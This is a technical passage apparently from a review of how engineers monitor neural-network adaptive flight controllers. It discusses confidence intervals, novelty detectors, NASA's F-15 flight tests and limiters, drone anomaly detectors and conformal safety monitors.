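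The index suits Type II learning, which uses a buffer. *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* explains that its stability monitors are designed to be very sensitive, to capture rapid changes as each new point arrives, and would not be effective with a buffer. For example, if the network trains only once the buffer is full, its nodes stay still between training sessions and the functions have no learning to track. At the next session, the functions may jump simply because the batch is new.

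The index doesn't need frame-by-frame changes, and it responds usefully when the buffer contains data from before and after a failure. Suppose 20 buffered points require a correction of 0 and another 20, recorded at the same flight condition after the failure, require 0.1. The best single output is 0.05, which is wrong by 0.05 for every point, and the half-width grows to about 0.10. The half-width shrinks again as the older points leave the buffer.

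Statistics that accumulate over a long time respond more slowly. If the first node in the table receives one new point with an error of 0.05, s rises only from 0.010 to 0.013 and the half-width only to 0.026. The error is then almost twice the half-width. An index built from such statistics is least reliable just after a failure, unless the software discards or discounts old data.

### The Bayesian confidence tool

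*A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers*, by Gupta and Schumann, describes a confidence tool for the Sigma-Pi network that treats each weight as uncertain. The tool uses Bayesian statistics to combine an initial distribution over the weights with the training data seen so far. The resulting posterior distribution gives more probability to weights that fit those data.

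Uncertain weights make the output uncertain. For the flown network, with its correction U_ad = WᵀB_a, let S be the covariance matrix of the weights. Then

variance of U_ad = B_aᵀ S B_a

and the 95 percent interval is U_ad ± 1.96 times the square root of this variance. Gupta and Schumann likewise assume normally distributed errors.

Suppose a network has one weight with an initial variance of 1, and its training data have a noise variance of 0.1. After ten training points with an input of 1, the weight's variance is 1/(1 + 10/0.1), or about 0.0099, and the interval at an input of 1 is ±0.20. At an input of 3, the interval is three times as wide because the uncertain weight multiplies a larger number. The interval also widens if the data are noisier than assumed, so with a noise variance of 1 it is ±0.59 at an input of 1. Another 90 points narrow it to ±0.20 again.

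Gupta and Schumann tried the tool in three simulations, each with a pilot command at 1.5 seconds. On the healthy aircraft, the network made a small correction for inaccuracies in the controller's model, and confidence dropped during adaptation before recovering. In the other two runs, a control surface also jammed at 1.5 seconds, at a different angle in each, and the corrections were substantially larger and the confidence intervals much wider. One of these failures brought the aircraft close to its stability limit, where the network's output oscillated widely with very low confidence. Because confidence also dropped in the healthy run, a drop alone doesn't indicate damage, and an alarm would need a threshold on the interval's width.

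Gupta and colleagues simulated a canard failure at 20,000 feet and Mach 0.75. The interval widened while the pilot made a series of doublets. It was much narrower during later commands, although the network was still adapting. The researchers take this as a clear indication that the network was learning to cope with the failure.

The doublets complicate this interpretation. Gupta and colleagues write that the doublets made the failure apparent and caused the network to adapt. Without them, the aircraft might have kept flying with a failed canard and a narrow interval. The doublets also make the network's inputs larger, which widens the interval even when the weights are no less certain. Comparing this run with one that applies the same doublets to a healthy aircraft would separate the two effects.

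Neither paper reports how often the correct value fell inside the interval. Experimenters could measure this over many simulated failures, since they know how they altered the aircraft and could calculate the correction it needs. A valid 95 percent interval should miss the correct value about one time in 20.

When confidence is low, engineers also need to know which weights are responsible. *Performance Estimation of a Neural Network-Based Controller* (2006) covers both the validity index and the Sigma-Pi intervals, and adds measures of how strongly each parameter affects the output and how certain that parameter is. In a weighted sum, the output's sensitivity to a weight is the size of that weight's input. A poorly known weight on a yaw input causes little error while the input stays near zero, but could cause a large one once the pilot uses the pedals.

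### What each monitor misses

| Monitor | What it examines | When it responds | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty detector | Data entering the network | When a frame leaves the region of normal data | Whether the network learns; failures whose data stay inside the boundary |
| Lyapunov-like functions | Match between the DCS and its training data | When the network starts to train on changed data | Errors in the training data; a wrong solution that the network has settled on |
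| Validity index | Quantity of data and size of errors behind each output | After errors accumulate near a node | Consistent errors in the data; the first moments of a failure |
| Bayesian interval | Uncertainty in the weights | When inputs or training errors grow | Consistent errors in the data; a failure that no manoeuvre has revealed |

The novelty detector can respond sooner than the other monitors because it does not need the network to train on the new data first. However, the other monitors can follow the network's recovery, while the novelty score of a permanently damaged aircraft may stay high for the rest of the flight, however well the network adapts.

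All the monitors of the network can indicate high confidence when the network is wrong. Suppose the correct value of the single weight is 1.0, but a sensor fault makes every training value 0.5 too high. After 100 points with an input of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, the Bayesian interval is 1.5 ± 0.06. The correct value lies far outside this interval, and more data from the same sensor would make it narrower. The validity index would also be good, because the errors are small and the data plentiful. The tracking functions would approach zero because the network matches its data.

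Adding the novelty detector helps only partly. If the sensor fault is large enough, the detector's alarm continues while the other monitors return to normal, but the same pattern appears when the network has correctly adapted to a broken aileron. *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* concludes that no single aspect of an adaptive system is likely to be a reliable indicator of correct operation. Here, even the combination of monitors is ambiguous, and distinguishing the two faults requires an independent measurement of how the aircraft flies.

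### Handling qualities with the network on

Gupta and colleagues made such an assessment in simulation by examining handling qualities, which determine how easily and precisely a pilot can fly the aircraft. Test pilots usually rate these on the Cooper-Harper scale, from 1 for excellent to 10 for loss of control. American military specifications also set numerical limits for three levels of handling. They require Level 1, the best, within the operational flight envelope, and allow Levels 2 and 3 in progressively more extreme conditions.

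To apply such limits, the researchers approximated the aircraft's pitch response with a much simpler model, called a low-order equivalent system:

q/δ = K (s + L) e^(−τs) / (s² + 2ζωs + ω²)

Here q is the pitch rate, δ is the stick position, K is a gain, L measures how lift changes with angle of attack, and s is the frequency variable of control theory. The other quantities describe what the pilot feels. The natural frequency ω sets how quickly the nose responds, the damping ratio ζ sets how quickly oscillations die out, and τ is a time delay. A long delay can lead pilots to overcorrect and make the aircraft oscillate.

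For the undamaged aircraft, the control anticipation parameter fell within Level 1. This parameter compares the initial pitch acceleration after a stick movement with the g-load that the aircraft eventually reaches. The researchers then compared the undamaged aircraft with a damaged one whose network had finished training, using a full simulation model of the aircraft and controller:

| | Damping ratio ζ | Natural frequency ω (rad/s) | Delay τ (s) |
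|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 1.1 | 2.9 | 0.005 |
| Damaged, network trained | 0.63 | 2.02 | 0.026 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the frequency did not drop greatly and that the added delay was small. The delay grew by 0.021 seconds, less than two cycles of the 80 Hz controller, but the frequency fell by 30 percent. The control anticipation parameter is proportional to ω², so it would roughly halve if speed and lift characteristics stayed the same, which could take it out of Level 1. The simple model also matched the damaged aircraft less well, so its parameters are a weaker guide to how that aircraft would feel to fly. The comparison did not include a damaged aircraft with the network off, so it cannot show how much of the remaining performance came from learning.

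Another set of simulations did switch the network on and off. The researchers changed the gain of the canards to values between −0.5 and 2; a negative gain makes the canards move in the opposite direction to normal. The network noticeably reduced the pitch overshoot after the failure at the negative end of this range, but made practically no difference at the positive end, where the overshoot was smaller to begin with.

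After the most negative gain change, the pilot's doublets produced the same response whether the network was on or off. Gupta and colleagues see this as a benefit, since the network should not affect handling. It also means that in this test the network reduced the initial jolt but did not improve the pilot's control afterwards.

These results cover only pitch. The researchers report no results for unwanted motion in other axes, although their criteria include it. For example, a failure on one side of the tail can make the aircraft roll when the pilot commands pitch.

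## Recorded flights and flight tests

Real flights contain sensor noise, turbulence and changes of manoeuvre that simulators simplify or leave out, so they are a harder test for any monitor. But recordings of real failures are scarce, even for drones. Two studies that applied one-class detectors to drone data tested them on simulated flights, and neither involved an adaptive controller.

### Detectors for drone faults

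In *UAV Sensor Fault Detection Using a Classifier without Negative Samples*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2019) modified a one-class support vector machine to keep stray readings in the training data from distorting its boundary. They multiply the slack ξᵢ of each training point by a coefficient cᵢ, which is 1 for points in the interior of the data and larger for points near the edge whose neighbours are far away. A larger coefficient lowers the cap on a point's weight from 1/(νN) to 1/(cᵢνN), so the point has less influence on the boundary. With 800 frames and ν = 0.01, a stray reading with cᵢ = 5 could have a weight of at most 0.025 instead of 0.125. However, ν no longer limits the share of training points outside the boundary, because five points with cᵢ = 5 can together weigh no more than one point could before.

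The test data came from a University of Minnesota simulation of a real drone, the Ultra Stick 120. The detector examined roll angle, yaw angle, roll rate, yaw rate and the rates of change of all four, 50 times a second. In one run the researchers twice added a constant error of 2 degrees per second to the roll-rate sensor, and in another they added an error that grew slowly. The simulated controller reacted to the false readings by moving the aircraft, which changed the other variables too.

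The table shows the percentage of normal samples that set off an alarm and the percentage of faulty samples that did not. Normal data are the positive class in the paper, so its "false positive rate" is the miss rate. Principal component analysis measures departures from the main directions in which the data vary, and the local outlier factor compares the density of data around a point with the density around its neighbours.

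| Method | Constant error: false alarms | Constant error: misses | Growing error: false alarms | Growing error: misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified one-class SVM | 3.7% | 5.1% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| Standard one-class SVM | 4.7% | 5.4% | 4.9% | 5.3% |
| Principal component analysis | 12.8% | 47.3% | 27.2% | 40.1% |
| Local outlier factor | 5.9% | 85.3% | 13.2% | 80.7% |

The local outlier factor missed most of the faulty samples because a lasting fault produces many similar readings, which form a dense group. This is a serious weakness in a monitor that has to recognise permanent damage. Modifying the support vector machine helped, but much less than choosing a boundary method did.

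The modified detector caught the growing error after five samples, or 0.1 seconds, when the error was still less than 0.1 degrees per second. It was this sensitive because the normal data came from straight and level flight, with every angle close to zero. A healthy aircraft starting a turn would also leave that region. Even in level flight, with a false-alarm rate of 2.0 to 3.7 percent at 50 samples a second, the detector would wrongly flag between 3,700 and 6,700 samples an hour as novel. The researchers tuned the kernel width with a grid search, but the paper doesn't say on which data. If they used the test faults, the results are too favourable.

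*Runtime Anomaly Detection for Drones*, by Tan, Minn and colleagues, presents RADD, a detector that combines 44 rules with five learned models. One rule, for example, sets a permitted throttle range during one phase of a flight. Software extracted most of the rules from logs of normal missions. The models, including a support vector machine, learn without labelled failures. RADD raises an alarm if a log entry breaks a rule or if most of the models classify it as anomalous.

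The logs came from ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot, flying a drone in the Gazebo simulator. The normal training data contained 450 entries from a route with four fixed waypoints. The researchers then simulated random healthy missions and six kinds of fault. The table gives the percentage of entries flagged in each.

| Simulated flight | Rules alone | Vote alone | Support vector machine alone | RADD |
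|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, random missions | 2.33 | 0.58 | 15.2 | 2.33 or 2.92 |
| Wind that prevented completion | 99.40 | 75.07 | 84.42 | 99.40 |
| Weaker wind, mission completed | 96.93 | 1.17 | 1.65 | 96.93 |
| Actuator at 70 percent capacity | 28.08 | 64.25 | 75.1 | 68.08 |
| Roll reading stuck at its maximum | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Barometer status stuck at zero | 100 | 2.52 | 3.65 | 100 |
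| Engine shut off in mid-air | 98.64 | 91.89 | 91.89 | 98.64 |

RADD's overall detection rate of 93.84 percent is an average over the six faults. The rate was only 68 percent for the weakened actuator, the fault most like the damage an adaptive controller is supposed to handle. By contrast, almost any check would catch the stuck roll reading, which corresponds to a drone flying upside down.

The support vector machine flagged 15 percent of the healthy entries but under 2 percent of those from the weaker wind, so this model alone would have been more likely to raise an alarm on a healthy flight than in the wind. Tan and colleagues suggest that the wind disturbed the drone so steadily that the models didn't flag its data as different. They chose not to rescale the data, so variables with large numerical values may have dominated the distances.

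The paper gives RADD's false-alarm rate as 2.33 percent in one table and 2.92 percent in another. The difference is almost exactly the vote's own false-alarm rate of 0.58 percent. Combining the rules and the vote would produce the higher figure if the vote's false alarms fell on entries that broke no rule. Most of the false alarms were isolated entries, so requiring an anomaly to persist across consecutive entries before raising an alarm could remove many of them.

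Tan and colleagues also tested two alarm thresholds for DronLomaly, an earlier drone detector that predicts the next readings with a neural network and raises an alarm when the prediction error is too large. Raising the threshold from two standard deviations to three reduced false alarms on healthy missions from 37.8 to 13.0 percent, but it also reduced detection of the engine shutdown from 94.5 to 5.3 percent.

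RADD's rules also help the operator see what is wrong, whereas a novelty score from a support vector machine doesn't explain the anomaly. Of 20 computer science students, 18 correctly identified the anomaly when they saw the broken rules, but only three did so from the raw data.

### What recordings of real flights could add

Running the detector on recordings of healthy flights would measure its false alarm rate directly, with real noise and turbulence, and the 3/T rule gives the number of hours needed. Recorded flights are much less useful for measuring how often the detector misses a failure. If a certain failure occurs once in 100,000 flight hours, a library of 10,000 recorded hours would have about a 90 percent chance of containing no example of it, and one or two examples wouldn't be enough to establish a miss rate.

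Engineers can add artificial faults to a recording, but the rest of the recording doesn't change. If they add 2 degrees per second to a recorded roll rate, the recorded roll and yaw angles stay the same. In Guo and colleagues' simulation, both angles changed considerably because the controller acted on the false reading. A detector would therefore be tested on a different pattern from the one a real fault produces.

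Adding a fault to a recorded flight is less realistic when the controller is adaptive, because the network would also have learned from the fault and changed how the aircraft flew afterwards. If a novelty detector only gives warnings, a recording can show when it would have raised an alarm. Finding out how the aircraft would have flown if the detector had withheld data from the network requires a simulator or a new flight.

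### The loss of the third X-15

An adaptive controller contributed to a fatal accident long before the F-15 project. On 15 November 1967, the third X-15, an American rocket-powered research aircraft, broke up while descending from high altitude, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. Its MH-96 controller adapted without a neural network, by raising its gains until the control loop began to oscillate slightly and lowering them when the oscillation grew.

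After an electrical disturbance, the aircraft drifted off its heading and entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound. It came out of the spin, but a strong pitch oscillation followed, and the controller failed to reduce its pitch gain as the aircraft descended into denser air. The gain system helped make the accident unrecoverable, though it didn't start it. The system had worked in dozens of earlier flights without exposing this weakness. According to Burken and Larson, research on adaptive control declined because of the crash.

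### The F-15 with a locked stabilator

NASA's modified F-15 flew with the second adaptive design, in which a Sigma-Pi network corrects the controller's command. Bomben and colleagues date these flights to 2006. The pilot selected a simulated failure and a version of the network from a cockpit display. One type of failure held a stabilator in a fixed position, and the other changed how the canards responded to angle of attack.

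When one stabilator is locked, pitch commands also roll the aircraft. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) reports tests of whether adaptation could separate the two motions again. Pilots flew with the adaptive network on and off while in formation with another aircraft, a task that requires small, precise corrections.

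Bosworth and Williams-Hayes report that adaptation generally improved the response in pitch, but that the aircraft tended towards pilot-induced oscillation in roll, where the pilot's corrections arrive out of step with the aircraft's motion and make it larger. Handling therefore has to be tested with a pilot in the loop, because a controller can follow its reference model more closely in one axis and still make the aircraft harder to fly.

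*Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) describes a check of NASA's simulator against a flight recording from a later version of the controller. In the recording, the left stabilator locked at its trim position after 7.5 seconds, at Mach 0.75 and 20,000 feet. The engineers fed the recorded stick, pedal and throttle movements into the simulator and compared its output with the flight. Angle of attack, bank angle and the three rotation rates matched very well. The network's yaw command did not, although it was very small. The comparison is evidence that the simulator is accurate for this failure, but locking a surface at trim is among the mildest failures on the list.

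### The F-15 with a destabilising canard

The F-15's canards normally move with angle of attack in a way that makes the aircraft neutrally stable in pitch when it has no stabilator feedback. After a disturbance, the aircraft then tends neither to return to its original angle of attack nor to move further from it. To simulate damage, the software multiplied the canard response by a number between 1 (no change) and −1.75. More negative multipliers made the aircraft less stable.

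Bosworth measured how close the aircraft then came to instability. After a series of standard manoeuvres, the pilot moved the stick back and forth at an increasing frequency. Bosworth calculated two margins from the response. The gain margin here is how far the strength of the feedback can drop before the aircraft becomes unstable. The phase margin is how much lag can be added before the same happens, measured as an angle. Dividing the phase margin by the frequency at which it applies converts it into a delay in seconds. The table gives both margins with adaptation off and on, and the gain margins are converted from decibels.

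| Canard multiplier | Tolerable drop in gain, off / on | Phase margin, off / on | Tolerable delay, off / on |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 46% / 52% | 47.3° / 47.1° | 0.24 s / 0.21 s |
| −1.0 | 30% / 53% | 41.3° / 47.3° | 0.24 s / 0.20 s |
| −1.25 | 25% / 41% | 27.6° / 41.3° | 0.21 s / 0.22 s |
| −1.5 | 18% / 44% | 17.4° / 46.3° | 0.15 s / 0.21 s |
| −1.75 | 7% / not yet flown | 12.4° / not yet flown | 0.12 s / not yet flown |

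At −1.5, adaptation more than doubled both the tolerable drop in gain and the phase margin. The failure had weakened the feedback at low frequencies, and the network strengthened it to compensate. But stronger feedback also makes the control loop faster, so a given phase angle corresponds to a shorter delay. For the two mildest failures, adaptation therefore slightly reduced the delay the aircraft could tolerate.

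The calculation behind these measurements requires a fixed system, but the network's weights kept changing during the stick movements, so Bosworth approximated them by their average. He compared the results with calculations for weights from different moments and judged the approximation reasonable.

Adaptation also brought the aircraft's response closer to the reference model, though a pilot could still notice the difference. Formation flight and air-to-air tracking with the canard failure were still incomplete when Bosworth wrote, so the improvement in the margins doesn't show that the aircraft was easier to fly.

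### Weights that did not settle

Bosworth criticizes the network mainly because its weights didn't converge, particularly after the larger failures. With the canard multiplier at −1.5, the pilot repeated the rapid stick movements without resetting the network. The weights kept changing, and one reached its lower limit of −0.5.

After the second set of movements, the aircraft matched the reference model better, but the feedback had grown stronger. This reduced the gain margin at high frequencies, where excessive feedback can make the airframe vibrate. The response also showed signs of a resonance at about 15 radians per second (2.4 Hz). The learning rule does not measure the stability margin, so it keeps strengthening the feedback to reduce tracking error until oscillations begin.

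Part of the error that drove this learning came from the fastest stick movements, which no aircraft of this kind could have followed, rather than from the canard failure. The tracking error during these movements exceeded the dead zone, so the network trained on it. Pilots don't normally move the stick this way, but Bosworth warns that gusts, evasive manoeuvres or an abrupt reaction to a failure could have a similar effect.

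A novelty detector ahead of the network might have flagged these movements, since they lie outside ordinary flight. But it would probably also have flagged the canard failure, which the network needed to learn from.

The weight on the pitch-rate error changed roughly in proportion to the size of the failure, as it should if the learning is useful. The weight on angle of attack moved one way during the stick movements and the other way when the pilot pushed the nose down after a turn, so its value depended on the most recent manoeuvres as well as on the damage.

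The network can keep learning even when the aircraft has no failure. The conference version of Larson and colleagues' report includes a simulator test card for a later version of the network under these conditions. The aircraft flew well, but four of the yaw weights grew throughout each test. The weights stayed small, and switching the network off disturbed the aircraft only slightly.

### How NASA limited the network

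The adaptive software ran on a single computer with no backup, so NASA's engineers assumed that it could command a hardover, a sudden and sustained movement of a control surface, at any moment. The pilots accepted at most 2 g of additional vertical acceleration and 0.5 g of lateral acceleration when the network disengaged. The engineers also required structural loads to stay below 80 percent of the design limit, to allow for errors in their load model and for the network's uncertain behaviour.

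The first safeguard was a set of limits on flight conditions. The network could operate only between Mach 0.55 and 0.95, between 15,000 and 35,000 feet, and at angles of attack between −4 and 12 degrees. Rotation rates, accelerations and stick positions also had limits. If any value went outside its range, the aircraft returned to its conventional controller.

In a simulated hardover, these limits disengaged the network at 6 g, which was too late because the aircraft's momentum still carried it to about 10.5 g. In a similar test in roll, the lateral acceleration never reached its limit, so the network stayed engaged.

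The engineers therefore added the limiter mentioned earlier to the network's commands. They call it a floating limiter because its limits form a moving window. Inside the window, the command can change as fast as the actuators allow. If the command keeps changing in one direction, it reaches the edge of the window, where learning stops and the command can change only as fast as the window moves. If it stays at the edge for 0.10 seconds in pitch, or 0.25 seconds in roll or yaw, the network disengages.

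After a stabilator locks at trim, the limiter's edge in pitch moves at 50 degrees per second cubed. It shifts by 5 degrees per second squared in 0.10 seconds, so a runaway command can grow little in that time. In a simulated hardover with a canard multiplier of −0.5, the limiter kept the peak vertical acceleration to about 2.5 g. Without the limiter, the aircraft reached 11 g, and loads on the forward fuselage were more than twice the design limit.

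The settings depended on information that a damaged aircraft wouldn't have. The window moved slowly before a failure, at a second speed for the three seconds after it, and at a third speed from then on. Engineers could set these speeds separately for each type and size of failure because NASA's software inserted the failures, so the limiter could receive the type, size and time of each one. After real damage, another source would have to supply this information, and a one-class detector could supply only the time.

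Before each set of flights, the engineers simulated hardovers at half-second intervals throughout the planned manoeuvres, so a 20-second manoeuvre needed 40 runs. If any run exceeded 80 percent of the design load, they flew that test only if a further simulation with recorded pilot movements gave a lower load. NASA therefore flew the tests in which a fault in the network was least likely to cause harm.

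The limiter could also be too strict. In some simulations of the largest failures, it disengaged the network within a few frames, when the aircraft most needed it. Burken and Larson report that the limiter disengaged the network 14 times in the project. They don't say how many times the network was on or what caused each disengagement, so we can't tell from this count how many were false alarms.

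According to the same slides, an attempt to verify stability with Lyapunov methods was inconclusive. Larson and colleagues, by contrast, write that a Lyapunov proof guarantees that the tracking error and the network's weights stay bounded. Both can be true if the proof held only under assumptions that the real aircraft might not meet. In practice, NASA relied on limiting what the network could command.

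### What changed between flights

NASA designed the system so that engineers could change the network without rewriting its software. Configuration files held the gains, the weight limits and a dead zone for each feedback signal. The pilot could also choose among three networks. For two of them, the pilot could choose among four sources of the sideslip angle, because the engineers doubted the quality of that measurement.

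The revised network, called Generation 2a, was designed to track the reference model more closely, cause less unwanted motion in other axes, and reduce the jolt when a failure began. Larson and colleagues add that it had to adapt quickly enough to help the pilot without causing disturbances itself. Burken, Hanson and colleagues then compared several adaptive designs on the same F-15 in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*.

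Bosworth proposed changes to what the network learns from. One was to include the stability margin in the learning rule. Another was to let the reference model adapt, so that a damaged aircraft would no longer have to imitate a healthy one's response. The network could then reduce its tracking error without strengthening the feedback as much.

### How far a few flights can be generalised

Bosworth reports results with adaptation for four canard settings, and adaptation improved the gain margin in all four. These were not a random sample of failures, because NASA selected ones that it could simulate safely and reverse at once. Even in a random sample, four successes would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a 53 percent chance that adaptation would not improve the margin in the next failure.

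Engineers can sometimes generalise from a few flights because they understand the physics between the test points. With adaptation off, the phase margin fell steadily as the multiplier became more negative, so engineers could reasonably estimate the margin at −1.1 from the values on either side. With adaptation on, the phase margin was lower at −1.25 than at either −1.0 or −1.5, possibly because the network's weights depend on the preceding manoeuvres as well as the failure. Estimates between test points are therefore less reliable for an adaptive aircraft.

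A single flight campaign was enough to expose the roll oscillation with the locked stabilator, and another showed that the weights didn't settle. But no practical number of successful flights could show that such problems will never occur with other kinds of damage.

### Gaussian process control on a quadrotor

Repeated tests are cheaper with small drones because a crash costs little, and nobody on board is at risk. Grande, Chowdhary and How flew the Gaussian process controller on a quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors, and published the results in 2014. The controller followed the commanded paths more closely than adaptive controllers whose kernel centres were fixed in advance. These flights extended the earlier wing-rock results from simulation to a real vehicle.

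The kernel independence test measured novelty as part of the learning, but it only helped to select which measurements to store as centres and gave no warnings. The flights are evidence that this selection works on real hardware. They didn't test how a damaged aeroplane with a pilot on board would behave, or whether a separate detector would notice the damage.

### DLR's flights with an input monitor

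NASA's F-15 used fixed limits to guard a network that learned in flight. DLR, the German Aerospace Center, has instead flown a monitor that looks for unusual inputs to a network that doesn't learn in flight. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes 12 flights of a six-rotor drone in October 2022. A neural network searched the drone's camera images for people on a landing site, as an air taxi might do before landing. The tests used mannequins in place of people.

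One part of the monitor checked whether the flight was within the operating conditions the researchers had designed the network for. These were altitudes of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second, camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical, and positions inside a set of virtual boundaries. The other part looked for out-of-distribution inputs, meaning images unlike those used in training. It reduced each image to four numbers: brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the share of pixels on edges.

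The researchers compared these numbers with the training images, first one at a time and then together. For the joint comparison they used the Mahalanobis distance:

d² = (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)

Here x is the list of four numbers for the new image, m is their mean over the training images and S is their covariance matrix. The formula accounts for properties that normally vary together. If bright training images usually have many edges, a bright image with few edges gets a large distance even when both values are ordinary on their own. A limit on d defines an ellipsoid around the training data, which is simpler than an SVDD boundary but can't follow a curved band of data.

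The drone recorded 6,993 images, and the researchers labelled 587 of them by hand. Across all flights, the network found 51 percent of the mannequins, and 74 percent of its detections were correct. In the images taken within the specified operating conditions, it found 87 percent, and 96 percent of its detections were correct.

The size of this improvement depends on the choice of flights. Six of the 12 were designed to break an operating limit, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. With fewer such flights, the overall results would have been better and the benefit of filtering smaller. The network also missed 13 percent of the mannequins when conditions were within the limits, and a check on operating conditions would not flag those misses.

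For the last flight, the researchers covered the lens with three layers of transparent tape to imitate a blurred camera. The highest edge value in the blurred images was 0.01 and the lowest in the other images was 0.1, so a threshold between them would have separated the two groups. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly differed. The monitor could detect this fault because the edge value, one of its four measures, responded to blur, but it would have missed a camera fault that affected none of the four.

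The monitor marked its results on the video sent to the ground and wasn't connected to the autopilot. The flights therefore tested whether it could recognise unsuitable images, but not whether an aircraft could respond safely to its alarms.

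## Whether novel data are dangerous, and what to do after an alarm

A novelty detector can keep corrupt data away from an adaptive controller, but a real failure also produces novel data. If a filter withheld every novel frame after a stabilator jammed, the DCS would keep supplying corrections for an intact aircraft when the pilot needs new ones.

NASA's flights of the first F-15 design couldn't expose this conflict because the software recorded the learned corrections but didn't apply them. *Neural Network-based Flight Control Systems* (2022) therefore describes that design as not yet really adaptive.

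### Holding back transients when a failure grows quickly

The West Virginia University group addressed this with the filter that holds back transients and lets lasting changes through. How well it works depends on how much time there is to tell the two apart after the aircraft is damaged.

Suppose damage makes an aircraft unstable in pitch, so that a 1-degree deviation in angle of attack keeps doubling, and the pilot loses control at 12 degrees. The filter waits for ten novel frames, or half a second.

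| Time for the deviation to double | Deviation when learning starts | Time left before 12 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 1.2° | 6.7 s |
| 0.5 s | 2° | 1.3 s |
| 0.2 s | 5.7° | 0.2 s |
| 0.1 s | past 12° | none |

The network also needs time to learn. The single DCS node described earlier took 2.2 seconds to close 99 percent of a gap. If learning had no effect until then, the network would be too late for any doubling time below 0.61 seconds even without a filter. The filter would raise that limit to 0.75 seconds, so waiting for it would cause the loss of the aircraft only at doubling times between the two limits. The filter matters more when the network learns faster. For a network that learned in 0.2 seconds, the filter would raise the limit from 0.06 to 0.2 seconds and cause most of the delay.

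Admitting highly novel frames immediately would avoid the wait but could also admit frames recorded during a violent gust. With a step size of 0.1, one bad frame moves a node 10 percent of the way to a wrong value, and ten move it 65 percent.

Another option would be to train two copies of the network, one on every frame and one only on frames that the filter has admitted. The controller would use the filtered copy until the filter declared a failure, then switch to the copy trained on every frame. This would remove the delay in learning, but the controller would still have to wait for the filter to declare a failure, and the computation would double.

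### Novel inputs that do no harm

The filter measures how novel the data are and for how long, but not whether the aircraft is in danger. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) distinguished novelty from danger in a simulated cartpole, where a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole hinged to it upright. Their controller was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 64 units.

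The researchers changed gravity, the pole's length and the pole's mass, and ran 100 simulations of up to 20 steps for each setting. A run was safe if the pole stayed within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre. They measured novelty by how likely the run would have been in the training environment, and safety by the smallest margin to either limit:

ρ = the minimum, over all 20 steps, of (12 − |pole angle|) and (2.4 − |cart position|)

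If the pole reached 5 degrees and the cart 1 unit, the margins would be 7 and 1.4, so ρ would be 1.4. A negative ρ means that the run broke a limit. (The formula compares degrees with units of distance, so the cart's position usually determines the result.)

For many settings, the likelihood fell sharply while ρ stayed high. On average, the controller coped with changes in the pole's mass, but it did worse as gravity increased and at certain pole lengths. A novelty detector would have raised alarms for harmless and harmful changes alike. Although the system is simple and its controller is fixed, this one example is enough to show that novel data need not be dangerous.

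### Predicting that the system will break a safety rule

Lin and colleagues propose monitoring the margin itself. Engineers write the safety rule in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how signals behave over time, and the software calculates ρ from the rule. At each step, the monitor does the following:

1. A neural network predicts the next five states from the last five.
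2. The software calculates the predicted margin, ρ̂, from those states.
3. It compares earlier predictions with what happened and sets an allowance C for overestimating the margin.
4. It raises an alarm if ρ̂ is less than C.

The allowance comes from adaptive conformal prediction, a version of conformal calibration that adjusts its own error rate. C is the (1 − δₜ) quantile of past overestimates, and δₜ changes after every step:

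δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ)

Here δ is the target error rate, γ sets the speed of adjustment, and eₜ is 1 if the latest overestimate exceeded C and 0 otherwise. The paper sets δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, so each error lowers δₜ by 0.0045 and each step without an error raises it by 0.0005. These changes cancel out when one step in ten is an error, whatever distribution the data come from.

This guarantee limits only the average error rate over time. After T steps, the share of errors is at most 0.1 + 21/T. At 20 steps a second, the bound exceeds 100 percent for the first second and is still 20.5 percent after ten seconds. The errors can also cluster just after a failure, when the alarm matters most.

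Lin and colleagues add incremental learning, in which the software saves the runs it predicted badly, groups similar ones and trains a new predictor for each group. They tested the monitor on two simulated cars with neural-network controllers. The first drove along a corridor using 21 laser rays to measure distance, and the researchers removed five of the rays or added noise. The second had trained with one other car on the track and was then tested with up to five.

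| Simulation | Method | Violations predicted | Alarms that were correct | Average warning, in steps (maximum 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five rays missing | Prediction alone | 48% | 100% | 2.9 |
| | With adaptive allowance | 56% | 92% | 3.1 |
| | With allowance and new predictors | 94% | 76% | 4.8 |
| Noisy rays | Prediction alone | 79% | 97% | 4.0 |
| | With adaptive allowance | 96% | 61% | 4.8 |
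| | With allowance and new predictors | 98% | 79% | 4.9 |
| Five other cars | Prediction alone | 82% | 71% | 4.2 |
| | With adaptive allowance | 97% | 54% | 4.9 |
| | With allowance and new predictors | 98% | 59% | 4.9 |

With five rays missing, the adaptive allowance alone predicted only 56 percent of violations, despite its 90 percent target. The target applies to all steps, and most steps are safe, so the monitor can meet it and still miss many of the dangerous ones.

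The best results came from predictors that had already trained on runs with the same kind of disturbance, so those results show how the monitor performs when a problem recurs. The rows without new predictors are a better guide to how it would perform when a problem first occurs, as when an aircraft breaks an aileron. The monitor also had exact data on the car's position and every obstacle, even when the car's own controller had faulty laser data.

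Lin and colleagues left the study of controllers that learn online to future work. In flight, the predictor would have the same problem as the network it monitors. It would have to learn from novel data to predict how a damaged aircraft will move, but some of those data may be corrupt.

### A warning for test pilots

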